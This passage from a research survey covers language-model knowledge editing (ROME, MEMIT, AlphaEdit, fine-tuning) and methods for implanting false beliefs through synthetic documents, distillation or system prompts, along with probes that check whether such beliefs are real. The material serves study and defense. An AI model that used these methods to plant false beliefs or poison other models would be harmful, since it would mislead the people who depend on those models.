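Taking the old keys into account reduces the total disturbance, but the nearby landmark still ends up slightly on the Paris side. With only two inputs, no edit can move the Space Needle to Paris without disturbing at least one kind of old key.

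### An early test on image classifiers

David Bau and colleagues used edits of this kind in 2020 to make an image generator draw trees in place of domes. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to classifiers. The user takes a picture of, for example, a car and makes a copy in which the car has wooden wheels. The activations that enter a chosen layer at the wooden wheels become the keys, and the layer's outputs at the ordinary wheels become the values. After the edit, which needs no class labels, later layers should receive roughly the same signal for both kinds of wheel.

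CLIP, a model that matches images with text, relied on a spurious feature when it classified household objects as iPods because they had a paper label reading "iPod". Santurkar and colleagues used one picture of such a label to make the model process the text as a blank area, which corrected every error in their test. Fine-tuning on the same picture also corrected many errors, but only with particular settings. It also tended to create new problems, such as making the model associate the written word with the class of the training picture or recognize real iPods less well.

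In another test, they edited an ImageNet classifier to treat snowy roads as roads. Their only example was a picture of a police van in which they had replaced the road with a snow texture. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicles in snow, while fine-tuning did not. On 246 standard test images that contain snow, the edit lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 91.1%, a difference of three images.

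They then restyled objects and backgrounds automatically to create many more tests. With three examples from one class, editing often reduced errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors on the class in the examples but typically caused more errors on other classes than it fixed. Adding examples often made this worse.

Both methods started from the same pictures, but fine-tuning used the changed picture and its class label, while editing used the original picture to supply target activations. If all the examples show cars, fine-tuning can lower its loss by making "car" more likely for every image, which doesn't help with scooters. A closer comparison would fine-tune the layer to reproduce the original activations, as activation consistency training does for sycophancy. Without that comparison, editing's advantage could come from the choice of target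 rather than from how the researchers found the weights.

### Editing a fact in a language model

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the method to language models and called it ROME, for rank-one model editing. To decide where to edit, they took prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", added noise to the subject's name and then restored individual activations to the values they had without the noise. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

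ROME changes the second weight matrix in one of these blocks:

1. To get the key, the developer runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the activations that enter the matrix at the name's last token.
2. To get the value, gradient descent searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones.
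3. The rank-one formula writes the pair into the matrix, with C estimated from Wikipedia text.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements, making one edit at a time. Each cell of the table gives three percentages. The first two are how often the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the true one, for the edited prompt and for paraphrases of it. The third is how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

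| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 / 24.7 / 78.1 | 16.3 / 18.6 / 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 / 87.9 / 40.4 | 100.0 / 96.6 / 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 / 48.7 / 70.3 | 99.6 / 47.9 / 78.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 / 96.4 / 75.4 | 99.9 / 99.1 / 78.9 |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to similar subjects or failed to carry it over to paraphrases, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. But ROME used the random texts, the KL penalty and the Wikipedia statistics, whereas fine-tuning minimized the ordinary loss on the new statement. The table therefore doesn't show how much of ROME's advantage came from the calculated weight change.

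ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the completion of "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Fifteen volunteers judged text from ROME's models to be more consistent with the new fact than text from the models fine-tuned with a limit, but somewhat less fluent. None of these tests checks whether the model reasons from the new fact. The next section covers that, including for AlphaEdit.

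### Thousands of facts

MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once. It no longer requires each new pair to hold exactly. If the columns of K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values, and M is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, MEMIT minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ · trace(ΔMΔᵀ).

The second part is a preservation term, equal to λ times the average squared change in the output for an ordinary key. Setting the gradient to zero gives

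Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λM + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where R = V₁ − WK₁. As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, λ sets how strongly the edit retains old associations relative to the new ones. For GPT-J, MEMIT's developers set it to 15,000, which gives the old associations as much weight as 15,000 typical keys, against a weight of one for each new fact.

In the Space Needle example, giving the four old keys the same weight as the new one moves the Space Needle only to −0.11 but leaves the nearby landmark at 0.33, still in Seattle. To compensate for incomplete edits like this, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how MEMIT recomputes the keys and the remaining gap after changing each layer, because each change alters the activations in all later layers.

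Edits to different facts about the same subject can conflict. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) points out that the key depends only on the subject and the text before it, so a person's birthplace and profession share a key if the preceding text is the same. A matrix can't return two different values for one key, so if two edits require different values, the least-squares target is their average.

### Directions that stored knowledge doesn't use

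MEMIT trades new facts against old ones. AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to avoid the trade by changing the layer only in directions that the old keys don't use. Its developers collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvalue of zero means that no key in the sample has any component along that eigenvector. Let P be the projection onto these unused directions. Then PK₀ = 0, and for any change Δ,

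(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

Suppose the layer in the Space Needle example had a third input that is zero for all the old keys and 0.5 for the Space Needle. A weight of −4 on that input would change the Space Needle's value from 1 to −1 without changing the values of the old keys. But the weight has to be large because the Space Needle's third input is small. A key missing from the sample could also have a nonzero third input, and the large weight could then change its value a lot.

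In real models, eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01. This makes the protection only approximate. The method also penalizes the size of the change and any disturbance to facts edited earlier.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B using CounterFact statements. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited prompts and 94.2% on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. On similar subjects that the edits should not affect, the original model scored 89.5%, AlphaEdit 67.9% and MEMIT 51.6%. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers the sampled keys at the edited layer, which evidently didn't fully protect similar subjects. MEMIT did much better on GPT-J, scoring 98.6% on the edited prompts, so the need for the projection depends on the model.

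### How much of an edit is training

These methods change the weights directly, but they compute the change by optimizing an objective. MEMIT's formula gives the matrix that minimizes the error on new facts plus a preservation penalty, and gradient descent on the same expression would reach the same matrix. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same two aims, preserving old values and storing new ones. ROME requires the new value to be stored exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the squared error in storing it. AlphaEdit instead requires the old values to be preserved exactly.

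The target values also come from gradient descent, and ROME's loss includes a KL penalty much like those in the previous section. The random texts before the subject's name work like data augmentation. For 10,000 facts on GPT-J, MEMIT's developers report 6.5 hours of computing to find the target values and 0.9 hours to calculate the weight changes. So most of the computation in "editing" goes to optimizing vectors inside the network rather than its weights.

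The line between the objective and weight routes is therefore partly a matter of convention. These edits are still distinctive because they change only a few chosen matrices, target an internal value and use an exact formula for the final step. Researchers could vary each of these features separately, but comparisons between editing and fine-tuning usually vary them all at once.

### What repeated edits do to a model

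The Space Needle example also shows how one edit can interfere with another. The first edit leaves the nearby landmark with a value of −0.2, and a developer might make a second edit to return it to 1. The formula then gives weights of (1.2, −0.4), which raise the Space Needle's value to 0.8 and put it back in Seattle. Satisfying both facts exactly would require weights of (3, −4), which would change the more distant key's value from 1 to 5. Each new requirement can undo an earlier edit or force larger weights that change other values.

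Keys in real layers have many more dimensions, 14,336 in Llama 3 8B, but 10,000 edits with independent keys would still constrain most of them.

Under realistic test conditions, edits interfere with one another a lot. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that no method it tested stayed above 30% reliability after 1,000 edits in successive small batches. The early batches worked well initially, but their reliability dropped sharply as later batches followed. MEMIT did best when it received all the edits in a single batch.

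Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, made 5,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, using six methods. Most methods collapsed well before 3,000 edits. Fine-tuning and ROME collapsed almost immediately, and AlphaEdit lasted longest. Performance dropped at the same time as sharp changes in how evenly the rows of the edited weight matrix were spread across directions. Their method, SPHERE, removes or weakens the part of each edit that lies along the main directions of the original weights. It beat the best existing method by 16.4% on average.

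The longest of these tests, in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), involved 10,000 edits in batches of 1, 20 or 200. An edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction, which is stricter than requiring it to be more probable than the old one. With one CounterFact edit at a time, AlphaEdit's scores on Llama 3 8B fell to zero for edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated facts. Larger batches worked much better on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, where AlphaEdit answered 0% of paraphrases correctly with batches of 1, 68.5% with batches of 20 and 78.1% with batches of 200.

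Five of the methods in this test add regularization to limit the damage from sequential edits. With single CounterFact edits on Llama, three of them (RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit) also collapsed. Accuracy on paraphrases was 25.7% for SPHERE, 15.5% for SimIE and 64.7% for GEDIT, the paper's own method. GEDIT completely protects the directions in which ordinary keys vary most and only penalizes changes in the others. Adding this kind of protection to AlphaEdit raised its success on edited prompts from zero to 77.8%.

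GEDIT also adjusts the strength of the penalty for each fact. For a single edit with MEMIT's formula, the output moves by E/(1 + E) times the desired amount, where E = k\*ᵀM⁻¹k\*/λ. With a fixed λ, edits with a low E tend to fail, while those with a high E usually succeed but disturb other facts more. GEDIT therefore sets each penalty so that every edit has the same E. In the Space Needle example, with equal weights for all keys, E is 1.25 and the output moves by 56% of the desired amount.

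An edited model can avoid collapse and still lose accuracy on unrelated prompts. Before any editing, GPT-J's accuracy on unrelated CounterFact prompts was 14.3%. After 10,000 single edits, it was 6.1% with GEDIT and 3.6% with AlphaEdit.

### Side effects after ten edits

Even a few edits can have effects that the usual tests don't detect. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues made ten sequential ROME edits to Llama 3 8B in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (May 2026). A standard test of values and personality, scored by the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change.

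Pope and colleagues then had the original and the edited model write full responses to the same groups of prompts. One language model read samples from each group and proposed a description of how the two models differed. Another had to use that description to identify which model had written new responses. The researchers kept only descriptions that passed a statistical test corrected for the number of attempts.

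On average, 41 of 135 descriptions passed for prompts about personality and values, 37 of 50 for prompts designed to reveal stereotypes, and 13 of 15 for questions about common misconceptions. The edited model often went off topic to discuss politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One edit changed an answer to Tirana, Albania's capital, so these topics probably came from the edits. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception.

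The differences were moderate. The second language model's average score at telling the two models apart was between 0.63 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But on the stereotype prompts, ten edits produced 37 confirmed differences, compared with 25 from training a similar model on a large collection of reasoning examples. Pope and colleagues tested only one set of edits, and only with ROME, which performs badly when edits are made one after another. They also didn't fine-tune a model on the same ten facts, so their results don't show whether that would have caused similar drift.

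### Fine-tuning done differently

Fine-tuning looks poor in most of these comparisons, in large part because of how researchers have applied it. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, matched or beat specialized editors on CounterFact and ZsRE with two modifications. They computed the loss only on the answer, and they trained on paraphrases and unedited facts as well as the edits. Training on unedited facts serves the same purpose as MEMIT's preservation term.

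Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found a more basic problem with earlier studies, which had trained on one edit until the model learned it, then moved on to the next. Ordinary fine-tuning cycles through all the examples repeatedly. When they trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 facts one after another, it ended with 51% success on the first 200 facts and 96% on the last 200. When they cycled through all the facts, it reached at least 97% on every group of 200.

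On ZsRE, cycling alone raised the success rate of one existing fine-tuning method from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral 7B. The success rate stayed near zero for a method that computes the loss only on the answer's last token. Updating the weights on several facts at a time also better preserved the models' general abilities.

Yang and colleagues then tried fine-tuning different parts of each model. Almost any part of any layer could learn the new facts, so success at editing a particular layer is weak evidence that the model stored the original fact there. They generally recommend tuning the second feed-forward matrix in a later layer because this does little harm to other abilities. The table compares the resulting method, LocFT-BF, with specialized editors after 3,000 ZsRE edits. Each cell gives, in percent, success on the edited prompts, success on paraphrases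 and average accuracy on five general benchmarks. RLEdit uses a trained network to predict the weight changes.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (benchmarks only) | 57.3 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 19.6 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 32.1 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 3.0 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 19.5 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 47.6 / 60.7 |
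| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |

LocFT-BF also worked at a much larger scale. After 100,000 edits, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored 99.8% on the edited prompts and 57.6% on paraphrases of them, and its benchmark average fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

LocFT-BF's weakest results were on CounterFact paraphrases, which put irrelevant text before the prompt. Qwen scored 11.8% on these with LocFT-BF and 40.9% with MEMIT. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use random prefixes to prepare the model for such text. When Yang and colleagues added the same kind of augmentation to LocFT-BF, it outscored both, so the gap came from the training information rather than the editing method.

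The comparison favors fine-tuning in other ways. Cycling requires all the facts at once, so a developer who receives a new one has to keep the old ones and train on them again. MEMIT also does better when it receives all the facts at once. Yang and colleagues chose which matrix to fine-tune by testing many options on ZsRE, one of the datasets in the final comparison. They also didn't report accuracy on similar subjects, which was fine-tuning's main weakness in the ROME experiments. General benchmarks might not reveal errors on similar subjects, or the kind of drift that Pope and colleagues found.

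In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) edited models with passages of ordinary prose instead of single facts, and measured the effects on unrelated knowledge. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings beat the best specialized editor by 6.8% on average, and by 10.8% with larger batches. On one Llama test, the fine-tuned model's answers to paraphrased questions matched the reference text much better (97.1 compared with 77.6 on a 100-point measure of word overlap). But part of this lead came with a larger side effect, as its answers about unrelated material were less similar to the original model's (50.0 compared with 60.2). On the other dataset, fine-tuning did better on both measures.

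### Language models that write weight changes

In weight-space programming, a language model inspects another network's weights and decides how to change them, whereas the editors described so far are fixed formulas or training procedures. In November 2026, Skianis and Likas tested four leading models on this task in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. Each leading model had to teach a small 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to do tasks such as naming antonyms or adding 7, using 16 examples per task. It could run the Qwen model at most 50 times and could not use gradients.

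The most compact solutions resemble a ROME edit that responds less to partial matches. The editor finds a vector v that makes the small model perform the task and a key k that detects the prompt's format. It then rewrites one unit of a feed-forward block to add v when k·x, the match between the key and the current activations x, is about 1. The block's nonlinearity makes a partial match add only about (k·x)²v, so a match of 0.2 adds about 4% of v, whereas a linear rank-one edit would add 20%. Of 87 completed changes to this model, 32 had this form.

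The table shows average accuracy in percent. The last column comes from runs in which the editors could use no task examples except the 16 supplied.

| Editor or method | Finished runs | All runs | Only the 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 79.5 (one data split) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.5 | not run |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0 | 87.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 92.6 | 81.0 |
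| Four fine-tuning methods | 86.5–88.2 | 86.5–88.2 | 86.5–88.2 |

In finished runs, the editors matched fine-tuning or did slightly better, and Claude Fable 5.1 typically changed only about 8,500 of the model's 494 million parameters. But the editors already had knowledge of the tasks and often wrote extra examples. When Skianis and Likas gave those examples to three of the fine-tuning methods, the methods' accuracy rose to between 88.2% and 90.7%. When they limited the editors to the 16 examples, only Gemini stayed close to fine-tuning. So the editors' apparent advantage on these tasks came largely from knowledge that was missing from the fine-tuning data.

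The changes generalized poorly to new wordings. When the prompt used a question-and-answer format, the models edited by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 13%, compared with 48% for a fine-tuned rank-one change. This fits the design, because the key detects a particular format. When Skianis and Likas showed an editor four wordings and told it they would score all four, average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%. But accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical change grew to 8.7 million parameters.

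Larger changes did more damage to ordinary text prediction. None of the 44 changes to fewer than 100,000 parameters raised perplexity by more than 5%, but 5 of the 14 changes to more than 10 million did. Gemini also edited a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for harder tasks. Its completed edits scored an average of 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for a fine-tuned rank-one change. Most of that lead came from tasks such as finding a word's last letter, where Gemini worked out the answer for every token in the vocabulary from its spelling and wrote the rule into the weights. Its unfinished edit of a 14-billion-parameter model for the last-letter task scored 99% but raised perplexity from 4.8 to more than 10,000.

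## Implanting a false fact by documents or by edit

If the Space Needle were in Paris, its visitors would pay in euros. An edit that changes only the answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" may miss such consequences, which researchers call ripple effects. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, to measure these effects. The editing methods they tested did not change related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt scored best.

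In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked beyond logical consequences and measured belief depth, the degree to which a model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in pretraining. A deep belief affects related tasks, withstands challenge and produces activations like those of true statements. "Belief" here refers only to these measurable properties.

They implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They used three methods: a system prompt, fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and AlphaEdit, which confines a computed weight change to directions that hardly affect stored knowledge.

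| Category | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

One of the egregious facts is that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

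### From a narrative to documents or edits

Each false fact starts as a narrative of several paragraphs about a world where it is true. In the cake narrative, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The narrative specifies consequences that a single sentence would leave open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, a model would need to be told whether the year still had its usual length.

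Synthetic document fine-tuning turns the narrative into training data:

1. A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for specific documents of each type.
2. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, then critiques and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of all 40,000 documents and mix in 40,000 ordinary web documents.
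4. They fine-tune the chat model with LoRA to predict this text, leaving the tag out of the loss.

The synthetic documents contain about 20 million tokens per fact and cost about $80 to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5, the model used for most of the experiments.

AlphaEdit needs a subject, an old object and a new object for each edit, so Slocum and colleagues split the narrative into single-sentence claims and had a language model rewrite each claim in that form. One edit changes 350F to 450F in the sentence "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F."

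This conversion loses information. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. A longer claim can tie the edit to the words before the subject, because the activation that AlphaEdit uses as the key also reflects them. Several claims about cake baking may also have similar keys and interfere with one another.

For the prompting method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts, and the researchers used the most convincing one for each fact.

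### Using the fact in other tasks

Three tests checked whether the models used the false fact when nobody asked about it directly. For cakes, the models had to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and give a rough estimate of bakeries' equipment maintenance budgets, which depend partly on how long ovens last at their operating temperature. A language model judged whether each response fit the false narrative or the truth, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses.

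The prompted and document-trained models usually used the implanted facts, though they used egregious ones less often in practical tasks. AlphaEdit largely failed, often implanting one detail of a narrative without the rest.

One false fact was that traders unconsciously prefer prices at Fibonacci ratios, a theory attributed to an invented researcher. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the model trained on documents based its plan on this theory. The edited model suggested Fibonacci price levels, which real traders use, but never mentioned the theory.

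Some of the generalization measured in document-trained models could come from their readiness to mention the implanted fact. On questions about consequences, the judge is instructed to count a response that fits the truth and omits the false details as evidence of the true belief, so the scoring may favor models that mention the fact often. Document-trained models are unusually likely to do so. One cited the Fibonacci theory as a reason for the growth of certain graduate programs when estimating their tuition revenue.

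### Challenges and longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues then told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. The researchers also asked the models to find errors in text stating the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact. The document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. When warned about false fine-tuning, one edited model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment, while the document-trained model repeated the invented 52–48 result.

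More reasoning did not consistently weaken the beliefs either. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In the cake example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. The model's position changed during the reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Current training may not reward models for questioning what they have learned.

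False facts that contradict basic knowledge were much more fragile. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text. Given the true and false narratives side by side, the models seldom chose the false one for these facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also reports that implausible beliefs are harder to implant.

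A model's probability of choosing the false answer before training helps predict how strongly it will believe the implanted fact afterward. Slocum and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between the two on four of five tests, and 0.39 on the fifth.

Detailed evidence in the prompt can override even beliefs that a model keeps when challenged with arguments. When a simulated web search returned the true narrative, the document-trained models believed the false fact much less. But for most kinds of fact, a search result with the false narrative shifted the original model's beliefs about as strongly in the other direction. The models therefore seem to defer to authoritative text in general, even when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining.

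### Telling belief from role-play

A model could pass all these tests by acting as if the fact were true without believing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that current measures can't distinguish this from real belief.

To look for a difference in the activations, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the implanted facts, then applied it to statements of the implanted facts and of the true facts they replaced. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious facts. But the prompted models stopped asserting the same facts under pressure, so this result is weak evidence of a deep belief.

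A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. For each fact, a probe trained on the others classified it as true or false. The true facts came from the same kind of synthetic documents, so a probe could not succeed just by recognizing synthetic text. The probes still identified most of the false facts, but they missed all the false events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated before it.

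A probe can separate two sets of statements without detecting disbelief. Words of surprise were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, and part of the probe's direction matched features for what is normal or conventional. The probe may have detected the documents' tone as well as their falsehood.

The researchers also compared the document-trained model with the original model prompted to pretend that a fact was true. The prompted model did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinize its reasoning. It was also less willing than the document-trained model to state subtle falsehoods or false past events when a wrong answer would cause harm. These differences rule out this simple kind of role-play as an explanation for the document-trained model's behavior, although training could produce a more persistent kind.

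Warnings in the documents had surprisingly little effect. Even when every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, only the egregious beliefs weakened. But when the researchers used a method resembling inoculation prompting, training the model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend, the model no longer believed any of the facts once they removed the prompt.

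### Mentioning the fact in the wrong place

Training on documents about a single subject makes a model more likely to bring up that subject. One model had learned the false claim that a US advisory committee unanimously backed the ALS drug Relyvrio. When asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, it offered Relyvrio's invented trial results as an example.

Mixing in web documents reduced this side effect, and the tag reduced it further. The model can learn to write about the subject after the tag while still learning the fact. Including the tag in the loss weakened the belief. Even with both the web documents and the tag, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

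Slocum and colleagues also tried to limit the side effect through the training objective. On a small Qwen3 model, they penalized departures from the original model's predictions on the web documents. At 100 to 1,000 times its basic strength, the penalty reduced the side effect and hardly weakened the implanted belief, but the tag worked better.

They measured these unwanted mentions only for document training, so the results don't show whether AlphaEdit has fewer side effects.

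### How much the documents themselves explain

The document method had 20 million tokens of text about each fact, while AlphaEdit had a list of short sentences. Slocum and colleagues also gave AlphaEdit many versions of each claim, but its results did not consistently improve. More sentences of the same kind are therefore not enough. They still lack the context that a textbook or news article would give the fact.

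A more tightly controlled experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts produced them. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the narrative, while the most varied came from about 20,000 prompts. Variety made little difference to performance on direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved performance on practical tasks, consequences and rough estimates.

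Much of the deeper generalization comes from the variety of the text. For the cake fact, a document about oven maintenance can connect the temperature with equipment costs, which a paraphrase of the recipe might never mention. Fine-tuning on paraphrases alone would have scored considerably worse on the generalization tests.

The paraphrases still worked well on direct questions. They contained roughly the same facts as AlphaEdit's claims, so AlphaEdit's overall failure can't be due only to a lack of variety. But the paraphrases also presented the whole narrative together and provided far more training text. A fair test would fine-tune on AlphaEdit's exact sentences, cycling through them as the best fine-tuning editors do. Without that test, we can't rule out that the conversion to short claims explains much of the gap.

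Some of AlphaEdit's weakness appears even with simpler facts. Even when an edit passes the standard tests, adding a carefully written prefix before the question can make the model give its original answer.

The amount of text matters less than these totals suggest. Beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For the more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using a larger set for the same number of training steps. For the egregious claim that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

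The size of the weight change doesn't explain the difference either. Rank-one LoRA adapters performed badly after one pass through the documents but implanted strong beliefs after ten. A very low-rank change can therefore implant a deep belief, though LoRA typically adapts many layers and AlphaEdit changed only one here.

A change learned from documents may also transfer from one model to another. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) investigates moving beliefs acquired in continued pretraining into a model that has already been trained for chat. The paper relates this to earlier methods that add the difference between two models' weights to the weights of a third.

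Variety also helps when a model learns a new fact without having to replace an old one. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, trained Llama 2 7B on 117 news articles published after its training data ended and tested it with 468 questions. Training on the articles alone helped only a little. Adding rewritten versions helped much more, especially when different prompts made the rewrites more varied. Even the 7B model's own rewrites were effective, so the benefit doesn't depend on a stronger model supplying extra knowledge.

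### Distilling a passage into the weights

The training objective offers another way to implant a fact. Distillation trains a model, the student, to reproduce another model's output probabilities. In 2023, Shankar Padmanabhan and colleagues used it to update a language model's knowledge. The teacher is the original model with a passage c in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the passage. For a text x₁, x₂, …, the student minimizes

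L = Σₜ D_KL(p₀(· | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where p₀ is the fixed original model and p is the student.

Suppose the passage gives 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes, and the text begins "For a sponge cake, set the oven to". The teacher, which has the passage in its prompt, gives 450 a high probability. Training raises the student's probability for 450 until it makes the same prediction without the passage. Consistency training against sycophancy does the reverse, training a model to respond as if part of its prompt were absent.

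Padmanabhan and colleagues had a language model continue a definition of each new entity, then used the continuations as training texts for distillation. Models trained this way could make more inferences from the definitions than models updated by ordinary fine-tuning or the other gradient-based editing methods they tested. Distillation also worked for up to 150 entities at once without worsening performance in other contexts. These experiments mostly taught facts about entities new to the models, which is easier than overriding an established fact such as the usual temperature for baking cakes.

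Distillation and document training are closely related. As with the KL penalty used against accidental traits, minimizing this divergence amounts on average to ordinary fine-tuning on text generated by the fixed model, here the teacher with the passage in its prompt. The match with synthetic document fine-tuning is only approximate, because there a different language model writes the texts from the narrative and then revises them. The similarity still suggests that the choice and variety of texts could matter more than whether the developer calls the method a change to the data or to the objective.

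Slocum and colleagues did not test distillation. Their prompted Llama, which could serve as the teacher, generalized well but abandoned the false fact when challenged. If the training texts included such challenges, distillation would train the student to abandon the fact too. Without them, the student might keep asserting the fact under challenge more consistently than its teacher, but that would need testing.

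### Leaving the fact in the prompt

Document training needs a new run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a particular field of its system prompt. They trained their main Qwen3-8B model on documents about 1,025 false facts. They placed each document after a prompt containing the fact it was about, and computed the loss only on the document. This way, the model could learn the general rule that anything in this field is true.

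They tested it on facts it had not seen in training. A response counted as belief only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. The belief rate on simple questions was 0.09 in the original model, 0.65 in a model trained with 100 facts and 0.86 in one trained with 10,000.

The number of documents per fact mattered less. In a smaller test with 40 training facts, belief rose from 0.21 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The original model scored 0.08.

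Most of the unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so Sutradhar and Roger also tested 50 false claims from two public datasets, half of them from RippleEdits. Belief in these claims rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. They used RippleEdits only as a source of false claims, so this result doesn't measure performance on the benchmark's own questions about related facts.

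The main model nearly matched models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact when asked about a fact's consequences or for rough estimates. The exception was facts about events after the end of the main model's training data. The main model also cited the prompt more often than the single-fact models in practical tasks and gave up its beliefs more readily when a user pushed back.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt narrowed the gap on several tests. But this trained the model directly on the behavior being measured, so it may have learned to hide its source without believing the fact more deeply. The researchers therefore also decoded words from its middle layers, where words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared about as rarely as they did for facts learned from documents. These words were already this rare in the main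 model before reinforcement learning, so hiding the source can't fully explain their rarity.

The shared model also kept most of its ability to tell real places and companies from invented ones, whereas the single-fact models lost more of it. But if its training data left out ordinary instructions and answers, the shared model often asserted false facts even when the field was absent.

The method looked less promising on a larger model. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on unseen facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

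## What later fine-tuning does to an edited fact

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting it, so a useful edit has to survive training unrelated to the edited fact. A malicious edit that survives endangers everyone who builds on the model.

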